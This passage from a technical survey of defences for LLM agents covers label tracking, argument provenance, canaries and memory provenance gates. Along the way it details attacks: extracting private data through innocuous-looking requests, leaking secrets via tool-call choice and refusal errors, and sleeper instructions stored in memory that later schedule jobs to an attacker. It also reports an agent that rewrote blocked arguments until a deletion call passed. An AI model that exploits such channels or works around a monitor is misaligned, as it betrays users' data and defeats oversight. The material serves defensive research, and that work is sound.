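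According to Kolluri and colleagues, CaMeL and FIDES have a similar scope and similar guarantees. Both keep untrusted data in variables and assume that the user, the planner and the tools are trustworthy. A CaMeL plan cannot depend on tool results, whereas a FIDES planner may read the contents of a variable but is then more tightly restricted. This difference does not affect the Project X summary, but it does affect a request to carry out the instructions in a file. CaMeL cannot write a plan for that request, while FIDES can read the file but must then ask the user before making a payment.

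A fixed plan is also easier to check, because software can examine every step before running any of them. *SPA* (2026) does this with a program-counter label, a label for the circumstances under which a step runs. For a step *s* with inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the label that the policy checks is

λ_eff(*s*) = pc ⊔ λ(*x*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(*x*ₙ)

where pc is the program-counter label and λ(*x*) is the label of an input. In Denning's statement "if *a* = 0 then *b* := 0", the program-counter label inside the branch would include the label of *a*, so the assignment would inherit it even though the value 0 contains nothing secret. The output of SPA's quarantined model gets its label in the same way, so an attacker cannot use that model to turn untrusted text into trusted text.

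These studies do not allow a like-for-like comparison of the performance penalties of CaMeL and FIDES. Kolluri and colleagues cite both papers for a loss of up to 30% in AgentDojo task completion under this family of defences, but they did not run CaMeL. FIDES also requires another model call for each question to the quarantined model, and Costa and colleagues did not try to reduce the number of calls.

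### Label creep

Joining two labels never produces a less restrictive one, so after an agent reads one secret document, everything it writes is labelled secret until somebody changes the label, even replies that have nothing to do with the document. This is called label creep. It is worse when agents work in groups, because an agent that only relays a message also takes on the message's label.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how much the arrangement of the agents affects the problem. In most of their simulations, a task consisted of 20 tool calls divided among five agents, some calls introduced a sensitive label, and each agent kept the highest label it had encountered. They measured lost usefulness as the share of calls that either introduced the sensitive label or ran under it. Their baseline was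 an ideal layout in which each agent communicates directly, and only, with the agents whose results it needs.

With four sensitive calls, the share of calls labelled was above the baseline by about 5 percentage points in a star, where an orchestrator passes on every message, about 4 in a hierarchy and about 3 in a ring. A full mesh, where every agent can contact every other, matched the baseline but has the most connections to monitor, with 10 for five agents and 190 for twenty. Using more agents reduced creep, and so did giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents. A developer could apply this to the Project X assistant by letting one sub-agent handle the mailbox and another the client invoices.

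No arrangement removed the loss, since even the ideal layout kept accumulating labels. Gregory and colleagues ran no language models, and a labelled call may still be allowed, so the figures measure how labels spread, not how many tasks would fail. The limit follows from their assumptions, because a system that can only raise labels can never lower them.

One solution is to pass on fewer labels. Costa and colleagues cite two examples. Siddiqui and colleagues identify which messages influenced a response, then generate the response again from those messages alone, so that it needs only those messages' labels. RTBAS, a 2025 system by Zhong and colleagues, selects which labels to pass on using the model's attention (how heavily it weighs each part of its input) and a language model acting as judge. The other solution is declassification, which lowers the confidentiality of data after the fact,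 for instance by adding the manager to the permitted readers of a summary. Kolluri and colleagues considered offering declassification in Prudentia alongside endorsement but decided against it. They argue that whether private information may be sent out depends heavily on the situation, so the user should approve each message rather than release the data in general.

### Private data that leaks through ordinary requests

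Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, give the declassification decision to a second language model. Their attackers plant no instructions to override the agent's task. They simply ask for things. In one scenario, Jane Thompson's assistant holds Mark Evans's mental health diagnosis, and Mark's former wife, Emily, wants it. The team devised three approaches for her:

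- She creates a shared page and asks the assistant to fill in its own section.
- She lists true and invented entries about Mark and asks the assistant to delete the wrong ones, so that the entries left over are the true ones.
- She emails a request to reply only with the word "completed", while a shared page asks for the full details.

The assistant's instructions contained a strict procedure for identifying a request for information, checking who sent it and obtaining Mark's consent. The three approaches still extracted 52.2%, 75.6% and 43.8% of the sensitive items, respectively. The procedure began only when the model recognised a request for information, and none of the three approaches looked like one.

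Their defence, FlowSeal, labels sensitive records by owner and passes the labels on to text derived from them. Code outside the model intercepts every call that writes or shares data. If the recipient is neither approved nor banned, a separate model receives the protected records and the proposed output, and answers only "safe" or "blocked". With FlowSeal, leakage fell to 0.5%, 2.3% and 2.2%, and the assistant completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 44.7% under the consent procedure. In a smaller trial with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the deletion attack extracted 34.7% of the items from an assistant with a different, model-based privacy check, and none from one with FlowSeal.

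The labels achieved this only with the help of the second model. When Shim and colleagues replaced that model with a rule that blocked every unknown recipient, leakage stayed low, at 1.3% for the shared-page attack, but the assistant completed none of the harmless tasks. With a rule that let everything through, leakage rose to 24.9%. They also prove that protected data cannot reach an outsider unless the second model wrongly answers "safe". FlowSeal also held back data that it should have released. When the owner was willing to consent, it delivered 32.7% of the requested items, while four prompt-based defences delivered between 61% and 86%, mainly because the assistant asked for consent less often with FlowSeal.

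Shim and colleagues did not test FIDES. They say it leaves enforcement to the language model, but according to Costa and colleagues, the harness checks the labels in code. How FIDES would handle the deletion attack depends on the tool policy. If the model had just read the diagnosis, the argument that names an entry to delete would carry the diagnosis's label. The harness would compare that label with the readers of the shared page only if the developer had classed deletion as a way of sending data. In the AgentDojo policies, the deletion tools had an integrity check but no confidentiality check.

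### What the formal guarantee covers

Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking of this kind can enforce a property known as explicit secrecy. Take one particular sequence of steps and let *g* be its combined effect on stored data. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be two possible starting states that agree on everything public and may differ in their secrets, written *d*₁ =_L *d*₂. Explicit secrecy requires that

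if *d*₁ =_L *d*₂, then *g*(*d*₁) =_L *g*(*d*₂).

If the agent takes the same steps, the public results are the same whatever the secrets are, so someone who sees only those results learns nothing about the secrets from their content. If the agent copies a salary into a public message, the message changes with the salary, and the property fails.

The definition holds the steps fixed, so it does not cover what an observer learns from the agent's choice of steps. Suppose an agent picks one of eight harmless public tools at each step, based on something it has read. Four calls can form 8⁴ = 4,096 sequences, enough to convey any three-digit code even though no call contains any of its digits. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary who sees the sequence of tool calls may infer limited information from the agent's decisions. Their model also excludes timing and the length of network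 packets.

A stronger property, noninterference, requires that secrets have no effect on anything public, including the choice of steps. Costa and colleagues reject it as impractical, because after reading any secret the agent could no longer call a tool that might write public data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues against this choice on the grounds that explicit secrecy is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, as they are for a language model, and that an attacker can leak secrets efficiently through control flow. It also objects that the FIDES proof treats the model as deterministic, although the same prompt can produce different answers. Its own guarantee is a form of noninterference for probabilistic programs, in which secrets must not alter the probabilities of public results. The guarantee does not cover what an observer could learn from whether the program finishes.

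All these proofs assume the labels are correct. The FIDES tests labelled an email's readers as its sender and recipients, but people forward emails, so the true audience may be larger. Labelling data too permissively is more dangerous. If an address book adds every sender automatically but is labelled as trusted, the harness will approve a call to the attacker's address, and the proof will still hold. Costa and colleagues mention that a system might relabel a document as trusted after a prompt-injection classifier has passed it. The guarantee for that document then depends on the classifier being right.

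Some tools will have no labels. Treating their results as secret and untrusted is safe but adds to label creep, while treating them as harmless could let secret or untrusted data past the checks. *APPA* keeps a list of the unlabelled sources alongside the label it has computed so far. The data can then pass through intermediate steps without triggering a refusal, but somebody still has to decide how far to trust those sources before a consequential call can rely on them.

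## Tracking single arguments, chains of calls and stored memory

A monitor needs a source for each argument of a tool call, because one label for the whole call cannot show which argument came from where. In a `send_email` call, the arguments that matter most are the body and the recipient, and they have different acceptable sources. The body of the Project X summary can come from outside emails, because summarising them is the task, but the recipient must come from the user or from a directory that outsiders cannot edit. Wang and colleagues point out that an ordinary log may show that an agent fetched a web page and later sent an email, but not whether the recipient, subject or body came from the page. The monitor also has to keep the source of each piece of data when it passes through other tools or stays in the agent's memory for weeks.

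### Different rules for the recipient and the body

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, argue that planted text becomes dangerous when it determines an argument that directs the agent's powers, such as a recipient, a file path or a shell command. Their monitor, PACT, gives each argument a role and each role a minimum level of trust. For the Project X assistant, the rules could look like this:

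| Argument of `send_email` | Role | Sources the monitor accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, copied and blind-copied addresses | Target | The user's request, or a contact list that only the user can edit |
| Path of an attached file | Target | The user's request |
| Body | Content | Any source, including the stranger's email |

PACT stores three things about every value: the set of sources that contributed to it (*O*), its trust level (τ) and any conditions it has yet to meet (*B*). When the agent combines two values, the monitor merges their records:

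merge(⟨*O*₁, τ₁, *B*₁⟩, ⟨*O*₂, τ₂, *B*₂⟩) = ⟨*O*₁ ∪ *O*₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), *B*₁ ∪ *B*₂⟩

A summary that draws on the user's request and the stranger's email therefore has the trust level of the stranger's email, which is high enough for the body of a message but too low for its recipient. If the stranger writes that the manager has a new address, the assistant can mention the claim in the summary but cannot send anything to that address. Trust rises only when a trusted procedure issues a certificate, and each certificate is valid only for particular roles. The developer has to mark the contact list as trusted, because PACT otherwise treats retrieved data as external. Without that mark, the assistant could never turn "my manager" into an address.

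FIDES policies can limit each argument separately, but every argument carries the label of the whole context, so Fan and colleagues are only partly right to classify FIDES as a design that judges whole calls. PACT tries to infer the source of each value even after the model has read everything, so it can be more precise than FIDES, but its inferences can be wrong.

In diagnostic tests where the researchers supplied the correct roles and sources, PACT allowed every harmless action and stopped every attack. They also prove that, for some tasks that mix trusted and untrusted data, any monitor with a single label per tool must either block a harmless call or allow a harmful one. In full AgentDojo runs, where PACT had to infer the roles and sources itself, it still stopped every attack on the three strongest of five models. Task completion on those three was between 38.1% and 46.4%, which is 8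 to 16 percentage points above CaMeL at the same level of security.

The inference combines exact text matching, fixed rules and a language model for unclear cases. On 20 real tools, it identified roles correctly 87.1% of the time and sources 77.4% of the time. Uncertain cases get the lower trust level, so many of these errors probably block useful work instead of letting attacks through. PACT does not cover harmful text inside a permitted body, so it would allow the summary that leaves out the missed deadline.

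### Checking what a call would do

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines argument tracking with a check on the call's effects. The harness first freezes the proposed call and compares each argument with values it has already recorded, linking any argument that matches to the earlier source. It also turns the user's request into a capability, which is a permission limited by purpose, resource, arguments, budget and expiry time. Only the authenticated request can create this permission, so nothing the model writes can widen it. For Project X, the permission might allow one email to the manager.

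A path check then looks for routes from secret or untrusted data to an unsafe effect, and finds the cheapest way to cut them. It can cut only links that belong to the pending call, because earlier calls have already run. An effect check compares everything the call would do with the capability. In the strict version of PACE, the harness applies these rules in order:

1. Refuse the call if the tool's description does not define the operation or one of its arguments.
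2. Refuse it if the capability does not cover every effect.
3. Refuse it if no available action would cut all the unsafe routes.
4. If the cut changes the call without blocking it, check the effects of the changed call and refuse it if they fail.
5. Otherwise apply the cut, which may block the call, change it or leave it alone.

Li and colleagues tested a more lenient version. It lets some low-impact calls through early, and it can restore a call that the path check blocked if the effect check approves it. It can also repair a call without rechecking it. The proofs for the strict version therefore do not cover every call in the experiments.

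The tests used eight benchmarks and three models. Across 79 comparisons, each covering one group of attacks, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 and tied for lowest in 14. In the worst AgentDojo attack group, attacks succeeded 0%, 5.1% and 8.1% of the time on the three models with PACE, compared with 48%, 99.8% and 100% without a defence. Task completion fell by less than three percentage points. An automated search that adapted its attacks to the target succeeded in 21 of 30 cases against an undefended agent and in none against PACE, though with so few cases the true success rate against PACE could be as high as 11.4%.

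Rankings against other defences are less certain. Li and colleagues measured attack success rates of 28% and 36% against CaMeL on two of the models they tested, while Fan and colleagues report complete security for it in their comparison. The teams used different models and ran their own versions of competing systems.

Another experiment on the Qwen model tested PACE with its parts switched on and off. The table shows attack success followed by task completion for two of the benchmarks.

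| Parts switched on | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% / 76.8% | 25.0% / 66.7% |
| Path check only | 0% / 13.6% | 0% / 0% |
| Effect check only | 0% / 64.6% | 1.7% / 36.7% |
| Full system | 0% / 67.2% | 0% / 33.3% |

Used alone, the path check has the same problem as a single label. An email to the manager that summarises outside messages contains untrusted data, and usually the only way to cut the path is to block the whole call. The effect check recovers much of the lost usefulness because the user asked for that email. This evidence suggests that most of PACE's benefit comes from the permission it derives from the request, so vague requests are a serious difficulty for it. The AgentDyn results also show that PACE loses more usefulness on some selections of tasks than on the full benchmarks.

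### Permission for the call to happen at all

Suppose the stranger's email asks the assistant to send the summary again whenever somebody replies. Each copy has the right recipient and an acceptable body, so a monitor that checks only the arguments would allow all of them. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, requires separate authority for the fields that direct a call, for its effect, and for the decision to make it. The harness writes the proposed call into a manifest, a fixed record of the action, the user, the policy version and the state of the system. It then makes three checks:

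- Trusted data must authorise the value of each protected field, such as the recipient.
- If the receiving system will interpret an argument, as it does with a shell command or a code patch, a validator must have approved the exact effect.
- An unused permission must exist for this particular call at this point in the task.

The harness uses up the permission and runs the call. If the call changes after the checks, it no longer matches the manifest and cannot run. The permission for Project X would cover one email, so the repeated copies would fail.

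Text from outsiders can still reach the body as opaque data, which means that the harness copies it without giving it any authority. It can reach a protected field only through a typed release, a narrow value that trusted code has checked for that field. With *W* for text an attacker could have written, *D* for a typed release and *X* for a protected field, the rule is

*W* ↛ *X* unless *W* → *D* → *X*.

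The rule also covers implicit flows. If the stranger's email leads the model to choose the client who shares the manager's first name, Santos-Grueiro treats the recipient as untrusted even though the address comes from the trusted contact list. To enforce this, a separate writer can fill in the recipient using only trusted data and releases meant for that field. If the operator runs the model itself, the software can also hide untrusted text while the model generates the field. The simplest form of this masking does not hide text that the model has already derived from the untrusted passage.

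In 400 runs of a coding agent, no call got past the gate without the required authority, and the agent completed 231 tasks safely. Of the remaining runs, 73 produced output the harness could not parse, 61 lacked approval for the effect, and 35 ran but failed the task. Because the gate is designed to refuse calls without the required authority, the absence of such calls shows that it followed its policy, but the policy itself can be wrong. When Santos-Grueiro audited the policies for 24 sinks, the first pass found 18 problems, half of them severe, including arguments that could change a system's behaviour but had no effect check. The audit found no remaining blockers after revision.

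A smaller test compared the design with a simplified monitor that tracked only the roles and sources of arguments. The simplified monitor stopped 12 of 20 attacks, the full design stopped all 20, and both allowed all six harmless actions. Santos-Grueiro built the simplified monitor for this comparison, so its result does not measure PACT itself.

### Following data through several calls

A monitor that checks only the immediate source of data can miss where the data originally came from. Suppose the assistant reads the emails, passes their text to a formatting tool and sends the formatted version. The immediate source of the outgoing text is then the formatting tool, which looks harmless. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) addresses this with ARM, a monitor that stores a session as a provenance graph. The graph has nodes for calls, the data they return, individual fields within that data,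 and calls the monitor blocked. Links show which call produced an item and which call used it.

Before a call runs, ARM follows the links backwards and finds the least trusted data anywhere in its history:

MinTrust(*c*) = min τ(*u*), taken over all data *u* from which call *c* descends.

The chain leads back through the formatting tool to the stranger's email, so the call gets the lower trust level and ARM blocks it. *Agent-Sentry* also uses the length of such chains, treating two or more untrusted retrievals in a row as a sign that someone is hiding a value's origin.

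The graph can also distinguish between fields that arrive together. A contact entry might contain a name the user typed and an address the software copied from a stranger's message. With one label for the whole entry, the monitor must treat either the name as untrusted or the address as trusted. ARM can give each field its own trust level if the developer specifies one; otherwise, every field inherits the entry's level.

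ARM tracks sources precisely but compares the whole call with a single threshold. It would therefore refuse the legitimate Project X summary, because the body comes from outside email. To allow the summary, a monitor would need both the graph, to trace the body to its source, and PACT's roles, to decide that a body may come from outside email.

Chinaei tested ARM on only three attack scenarios, which he built by hand to cover chains of calls, mixed fields and leaks through refusals. ARM blocked all three. A baseline that checked only whether a value had appeared earlier in the session blocked none, but Chinaei says that it does not represent FIDES or similar systems. FIDES would probably have caught the chain of calls, because it passes labels on at every step. The tests show that the graph can represent these cases, but they do not measure false alarms or performance in long sessions.

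### What an attacker can learn from a refusal

Refusing a call can itself reveal information. In Chinaei's example, an attacker plants text instructing an agent to read `/etc/shadow`, the file where Linux stores password hashes. The monitor refuses the call, and the agent receives the error "permission denied" instead of the "file not found" that a missing file would have produced. The agent then emails the attacker that the file exists. No protected data entered the context, so the email contains no labeled data to track. By testing many paths, an attacker could map which files exist and which ones the monitor protects.

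ARM records a refused call as a node, links it to the next call on the assumption that the refusal may have influenced it, and blocks that next call. This catches an agent that tests a file and immediately reports the result, but it also blocks an agent that responds to a refusal by trying a permitted route. Chinaei acknowledges these false alarms and says that the rule can miss leaks that happen several steps later. Li and colleagues list visible refusals as a channel that remains open in PACE too.

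A harness could reduce the leak by returning the same error for protected and missing files, but the agent would still learn something whenever the monitor refused a call that would otherwise have succeeded.

### What AGATE's false alarms show about matching text

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that connects to three existing agent harnesses. It checks who authorised an action separately from where the action's data came from. Authority comes from the operator's settings or from an approval that the harness reports, and text cannot create an approval. By default, an approval covers one exact set of arguments in one session and expires after 30 minutes or three uses. In one scenario, a planted memory file claimed that the user had approved certain refunds indefinitely. With no tools approved in advance, AGATE blocked the refund request.

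A ledger of effects groups requests by what they act on, such as a file or a web address. If the agent tries to repeat an effect, the gate requires a new approval, even if the request is worded differently. The operator's advance permissions are weaker for email, because one matching address can satisfy the check on recipients. A permission to write to the manager might therefore let through a message that also blind-copies someone else.

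To track data, AGATE registers text as it enters the agent. It stores fingerprints of 12-character stretches and looks for them in outgoing arguments. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, and the data checks refused at least one action in six of them. There were eight refusals in total:

- Five blocked legitimate reuse of a file's content.
- Two came from files that merely shared a name with a registered file.
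- One correctly applied a rule in the configuration.

A text match shows that the agent copied something, but not whether the user wanted it copied. File processing is mostly copying, so false alarms are hard to avoid. Attackers can also evade matching by changing the text. In a mailbox scenario, AGATE refused a call because of its data, the agent rewrote the arguments, and a call to a simulated permanent-deletion tool then went through. Zhang and colleagues removed four other false alarms by ignoring fields that only describe a command, but that does not help when the copied text is in the content the agent needs to send. They did not measure how many harmless tasks failed because of the refusals.

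The paper also contains 153 attack-chain records: 76 from incidents and earlier studies, 49 from tests of different ways to present an attack, and 28 added to widen coverage. Each records whether an agent carried out or refused an attack, and many of the runs had no monitor, so 153 is not the number of attacks AGATE stopped. Agents carried out 26% of the attacks when the text exposed the malicious purpose and 44% when it looked like routine work. The two groups used different tasks, but the gap suggests that a monitor should track data instead of looking for suspicious wording.

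### Labels that survive into later sessions

An attack can also take effect long after the agent reads the malicious text. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes an email that suggests a "daily health check" and includes the attacker's web address. The agent saves a summary in its memory. Days later, the user asks the agent to set up the health check from that email, and the agent schedules a job that contacts the attacker. By then the original email may no longer be in the context, and the request did come from the user. If the monitor discards labels at the end of a session, the saved note looks like the agent's own knowledge.

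The label therefore has to be stored with the data and pass to everything the agent makes from it, including notes, reusable skills and scheduled jobs. Maloyan and Namiot define two functions for this. The tag function τ(*b*) records the channel, person and device from which an item *b* arrived. The provenance state Π(*b*) records every source that contributed to it. If the agent derives a new item from items *b*₁ to *b*ₙ using some operation *f*, then

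Π(*f*(*b*₁, …, *b*ₙ)) = τ(*b*₁) ∪ Π(*b*₁) ∪ … ∪ τ(*b*ₙ) ∪ Π(*b*ₙ).

This is Denning's rule for combining labels, applied to everything the agent stores. In the health-check example, it works as follows:

1. The software that receives the email tags it with its sender.
2. When the agent writes the summary to memory, the note inherits the sender's tag.
3. When the agent retrieves the note days later, the monitor adds the tag to the sources of the next action.
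4. The model's request to schedule the job inherits the tag too, even if the model has rephrased everything.
5. Before the harness creates the job, the monitor finds an untrusted source and refuses unless the owner approves.

The monitor makes this last check when the agent creates the job, because the job may later run outside the agent. An action may proceed only if all its sources are trusted or the owner has approved that exact action. Each approval can be used only once, expires, and arrives through a separate device that the model cannot control. The design specifies ten points at which the monitor must intervene, five to record sources and five to decide on actions.

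Other systems handle stored text more simply. AGATE saves supported changes to protected memory files as drafts until the operator approves them, but a shell command could make the same change without creating a draft. Santos-Grueiro treats copied text as untrusted again whenever another agent reads it. NeuroTaint connects events across sessions in a graph.

Persistent labels also make label creep last longer. Maloyan and Namiot count everything in the context since the session began as a possible influence on the next action. After reading the stranger's email, the Project X assistant would therefore need the owner's approval to send any summary, and a note from that session would bring the same restriction into the next session.

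The paper proves that, if seven assumptions hold, the gate allows only actions with trusted sources or a valid approval. One assumption is that every read and write passes through the monitor. A skill that can act on the computer directly would break this assumption, so the design also needs a sandbox, an environment that limits what programs can reach.

Maloyan and Namiot offer a specification and a theorem, but no deployed runtime and no measurements of how well the gate works. Their reference code implements the decision rule, and an adapter covers five of the ten points using stand-ins for parts of a real agent. In a small test of the attack, they gave a model the saved note with the security warning that the OpenClaw agent places around outside content. The model still scheduled a job with the attacker's address in 19 of 20 trials.

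## Tracing an outbound message to its source from the agent's logs

An auditor can work backwards from a message the agent sent, searching the log for the text that shaped it, instead of passing labels forwards. This needs only the text that entered and left the model, so it also works with commercial models whose owners do not expose the internals.

Wang and colleagues recommend that the record of a tool call also list the later steps that used its result. The harness cannot log those steps directly, because the model combines its inputs internally. NeuroTaint, a system by Cai and colleagues, infers the missing links by comparing the arguments of each sink call with the text of earlier sources. It applies four tests in order, from the most exact to the most tolerant, and stops at the first match.

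| Test | What it can find | When it reports a match |
|---|---|---|
| Canary | Exact copying | The planted string appears in an argument |
| Longest common subsequence | Partial copying | The score is at least 0.15 |
| Embedding similarity | Rewording of the whole source | The score is at least 0.60, or 0.85 for text retrieved from a document store or memory |
| Chunked similarity | Rewording of one part of a long source | A chunk scores above 0.60 and coverage is at least 0.10 |

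If all four fail, a fifth test asks whether the agent would have made the call without the source.

### Canaries in copied text

A canary is a unique random string, κ, that the monitor adds to the data a tool returns. If it later turns up in an outgoing argument, the model must have copied it from there:

σ₁ = 1 if κ occurs in *d*_sink, and 0 otherwise.

Here *d*_sink is the argument under test. For Project X, each email would need its own canary, because one string for the whole mailbox could not separate the stranger from the colleagues. A chance match is practically impossible, so a hit is strong evidence. (Fake credentials that reveal a theft use the same idea for another purpose.)

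A missing canary is much weaker evidence than a present one. Cai and colleagues argue that a canary at the end of a document survives most summarising that cuts off the end of long texts, but cutting off the end would remove the canary first. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang and Zhang (2026) tracked planted strings through two agents. The first agent read a poisoned web page and saved a summary to memory, and the second read the summary and sent a report. With GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek, the string survived every step in every run. With GPT-5-mini it reached memory in 3 of 20 runs, and with two Claude models in none of 40.

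The Claude summaries were still accurate, so the page's information had reached memory without the canary. A monitor that relied on canaries would have missed this transfer. The test is not a perfect match for NeuroTaint, because Wang and Zhang put the string inside the malicious instruction, and Claude may have dropped both together. Summaries might keep a harmless-looking string after an ordinary email more often or less often.

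A monitor can look for canaries while the model is still generating output. CanaryRAG, the detector in *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026), does this to stop people from extracting private document collections. A canary can span several tokens and be split across two blocks of output, so CanaryRAG searches each block together with the one before it. Any canary no longer than a block then falls entirely within at least one search.

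### Overlapping words and similar meaning

The second test needs no planted string. It finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps, and divides its length by that of the shorter text:

σ₂ = |LCS(*d*_src, *d*_sink)| / min(|*d*_src|, |*d*_sink|)

The colleague's message "we will miss the March date" and the agent's summary "delivery moves to the second quarter" have six words each and share only "the". The score is 1/6, or about 0.17, which passes the threshold of 0.15. The test correctly links the two, but only because both contain "the", so the unrelated sentence "lunch is at the usual place" would have scored the same.

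Cai and colleagues set the threshold low because arguments tend to be short, so they consider even a small overlap informative. The test can still miss a dangerous overlap. In their example for the next test, a model rewrites a planted seven-word instruction as a nine-word sentence and keeps only the attacker's address. That scores 1/7 when counted in words, or 0.14, just below the threshold. NeuroTaint scores each argument separately, so the address would score 1 if it were alone in the recipient field. The test is therefore more useful when the harness records recipients and body as separate arguments.

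The third test compares meaning. A small model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2 converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

σ₃ = **e**(*d*_src) · **e**(*d*_sink) / (‖**e**(*d*_src)‖ ‖**e**(*d*_sink)‖)

This can connect the missed March date with the second-quarter delivery, although the exact score depends on the embedding model. It works poorly when the relevant sentence sits in a long web page, because the rest of the page dilutes the comparison. The fourth test therefore splits the source into chunks *c*₁ to *c*ₘ of a few sentences each and takes the best score:

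σ₄ = max σ₃(*c*ᵢ, *d*_sink), taken over all chunks *c*ᵢ.

NeuroTaint reports a flow if any one of its tests matches. Each extra test can find flows that the others miss, but it can also raise false alarms of its own.

### Asking whether the agent would still have acted

A source can influence an outbound message even when none of its text appears in the message body. In an example from Cai and colleagues, a fake policy email tells an agent to forward all mail to an outside address. When the agent forwards a customer's message, the body contains nothing from the policy email. NeuroTaint replaces the suspect source with a neutral placeholder, such as "No relevant information found", and tests whether the agent would still make the tool call. If it would not, NeuroTaint reports an implicit flow.

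This fifth test runs only if the first four find nothing, so NeuroTaint can miss a source when a message has several. Suppose the stranger's email makes the assistant resend the Project X summary after every reply. Each extra copy matches the colleagues' emails, so NeuroTaint, by its published rules, would report those emails and never test the stranger's.

Cai and colleagues describe the test as asking the agent again, but their published prompt is for a judge model. The judge receives the original history and a version with the placeholder, then predicts whether the agent would still call the tool with the same arguments. It also gives a confidence figure, which they acknowledge is self-reported and not a calibrated probability. The judge's input also includes the attacker's text, so a planted explanation of why the call was necessary could influence its prediction.

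Running an edited prompt gives stronger evidence than predicting the edit's effect. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) edited a detail of a prompt, collected 30 responses to each version and compared how often a behaviour occurred. In one case, Google's Gemma model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's two parameters. They used thousands of such results to test how well models predict the effect of an edit. They accept that some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edited prompt, and note that anyone who can query the model can run it.

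*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) cites a benchmark on which the best model judges correctly identified the step that made a group of agents fail only about 14% of the time. Picking out one step among many is harder than answering yes or no about one email, so the figure does not apply to NeuroTaint. Instead of using a model judge, Shah reruns the agent several times from a chosen step and measures how the share of bad outcomes changes.

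Rerunning an agent from an early step resamples every later decision, so even an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which deciding again still changes the outcome by more than chance. If a failure needs two bad steps, correcting either one prevents it, so each looks fully responsible. Shah divides the responsibility using Shapley values, which average a step's effect over different combinations of the other steps. In a synthetic case with two equal causes and a combined effect of 0.91, the method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45. These checks used artificial systems with known causes, and the agent demonstrations used simulated tools because a rerun with real ones could send the email again.

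NeuroTaint removes one source at a time and reports both when it judges that two sources jointly caused a call. It would fail if either of two emails were enough to trigger the call, because removing one leaves the other in place, and even a perfect judge would answer both times that the agent would still act. An attacker could arrange this by sending the same email twice.

### Keeping the trail across sessions

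When the assistant saves a note and uses it days later, the original emails are no longer in the context, so the five tests have nothing to compare. NeuroTaint therefore keeps a graph of tool calls on disk. Each node holds a call's tool, arguments, source labels and session, and each link records which test connected two calls and with what confidence.

In one example, an agent stores a confidential financial forecast in Mem0, a memory service for agents, and writes a report three days later. The trail survives as follows:

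1. When the agent stores the forecast, NeuroTaint saves the source labels in a metadata field beside the text.
2. At the end of the session, it writes the full graph and list of labels to disk.
3. The next session loads both, and when the agent retrieves the forecast, NeuroTaint restores its labels.
4. When the agent calls the tool that writes the report, NeuroTaint runs the tests against the restored source.

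Retrieving the note does not raise an alarm. Maloyan and Namiot's design requires approval for a later action based on a stored note's untrusted label alone, whereas NeuroTaint uses the label only to decide which sources to test. NeuroTaint's approach limits label creep, but it can miss a real influence if the tests fail. Also, if a script copies the note into a file without that metadata, the restored graph has no direct link to the copy.

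### What TaintBench measured

Cai and colleagues built TaintBench to test whether a detector can distinguish a real flow from a run that merely contains a source and a sink. It has 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 agent frameworks. Half are designed so that attacker-controlled content reaches or influences the sink, and half so that it does neither. Two authors reviewed every scenario template before computing any results. The agents ran on GPT-4.1-mini, partly because stronger models sometimes refuse before reaching the sink, which lowers measured recall. A scenario counted as flagged if the detector flagged at least three of its five runs.

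NeuroTaint detected 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. The table shows how many scenarios of each type NeuroTaint and the FIDES baseline flagged. The percentages are recall, the share of real flows detected.

| Scenario type | Scenarios | NeuroTaint flagged | FIDES flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow: exact canary | 15 | 15 (100%) | 9 (60%) |
| Flow: copied words | 45 | 45 (100%) | 36 (80%) |
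| Flow: similar meaning | 85 | 75 (88%) | 40 (47%) |
| Flow: part of a long source | 15 | 15 (100%) | 6 (40%) |
| Flow: influence without content | 40 | 37 (93%) | 17 (43%) |
| No flow: source and sink both occur | 140 | 1 | 94 |
| No flow: clean run | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| No flow: same topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| No flow: model already knew the content | 6 | 1 | 3 |

Repeated rewording caused seven of the misses, more than half, in scenarios where the content passed through several steps. An agent might turn the missed March date into a note about second-quarter delivery, then turn that note into a warning about annual revenue. Each version resembles the one before it, but the last may not resemble the first closely enough to pass the threshold. Two more misses came from the 30 scenarios that crossed sessions or agents, one from a deliberately borderline case, and three from cases where a source influenced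 the message without sharing content with it.

The false alarms are more worrying for an email assistant, because most business mailboxes contain many messages on the same topics. NeuroTaint flagged all 14 scenarios in which the outgoing text shared a topic with a source but did not come from it. The embedding tests measure similarity of meaning, so they cannot show whether the agent took a fact about Project X from the stranger's email or from a colleague's email on the same subject.

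Of NeuroTaint's 203 alarms, 187 were correct, a precision of 92%. But only 14 of the 200 scenarios without a flow shared a topic with the source. If 100 had, and NeuroTaint had raised a false alarm on every one, precision would have fallen to about 65%.

### The comparison with FIDES

Cai and colleagues summarise the comparison with F1, a score that combines precision and recall. With TP for correct alarms, FP for false alarms and FN for misses,

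F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

NeuroTaint scored 0.928 (374/403) and FIDES scored 0.522 (216/414). A detector that flagged all 400 scenarios would have scored 0.667, so the FIDES result is low enough to need an explanation.

FIDES raised 106 false alarms, partly because it enforces a policy rather than proving that information moved. Most of them came from scenarios where a source and a sink both occurred but no information flowed between them.

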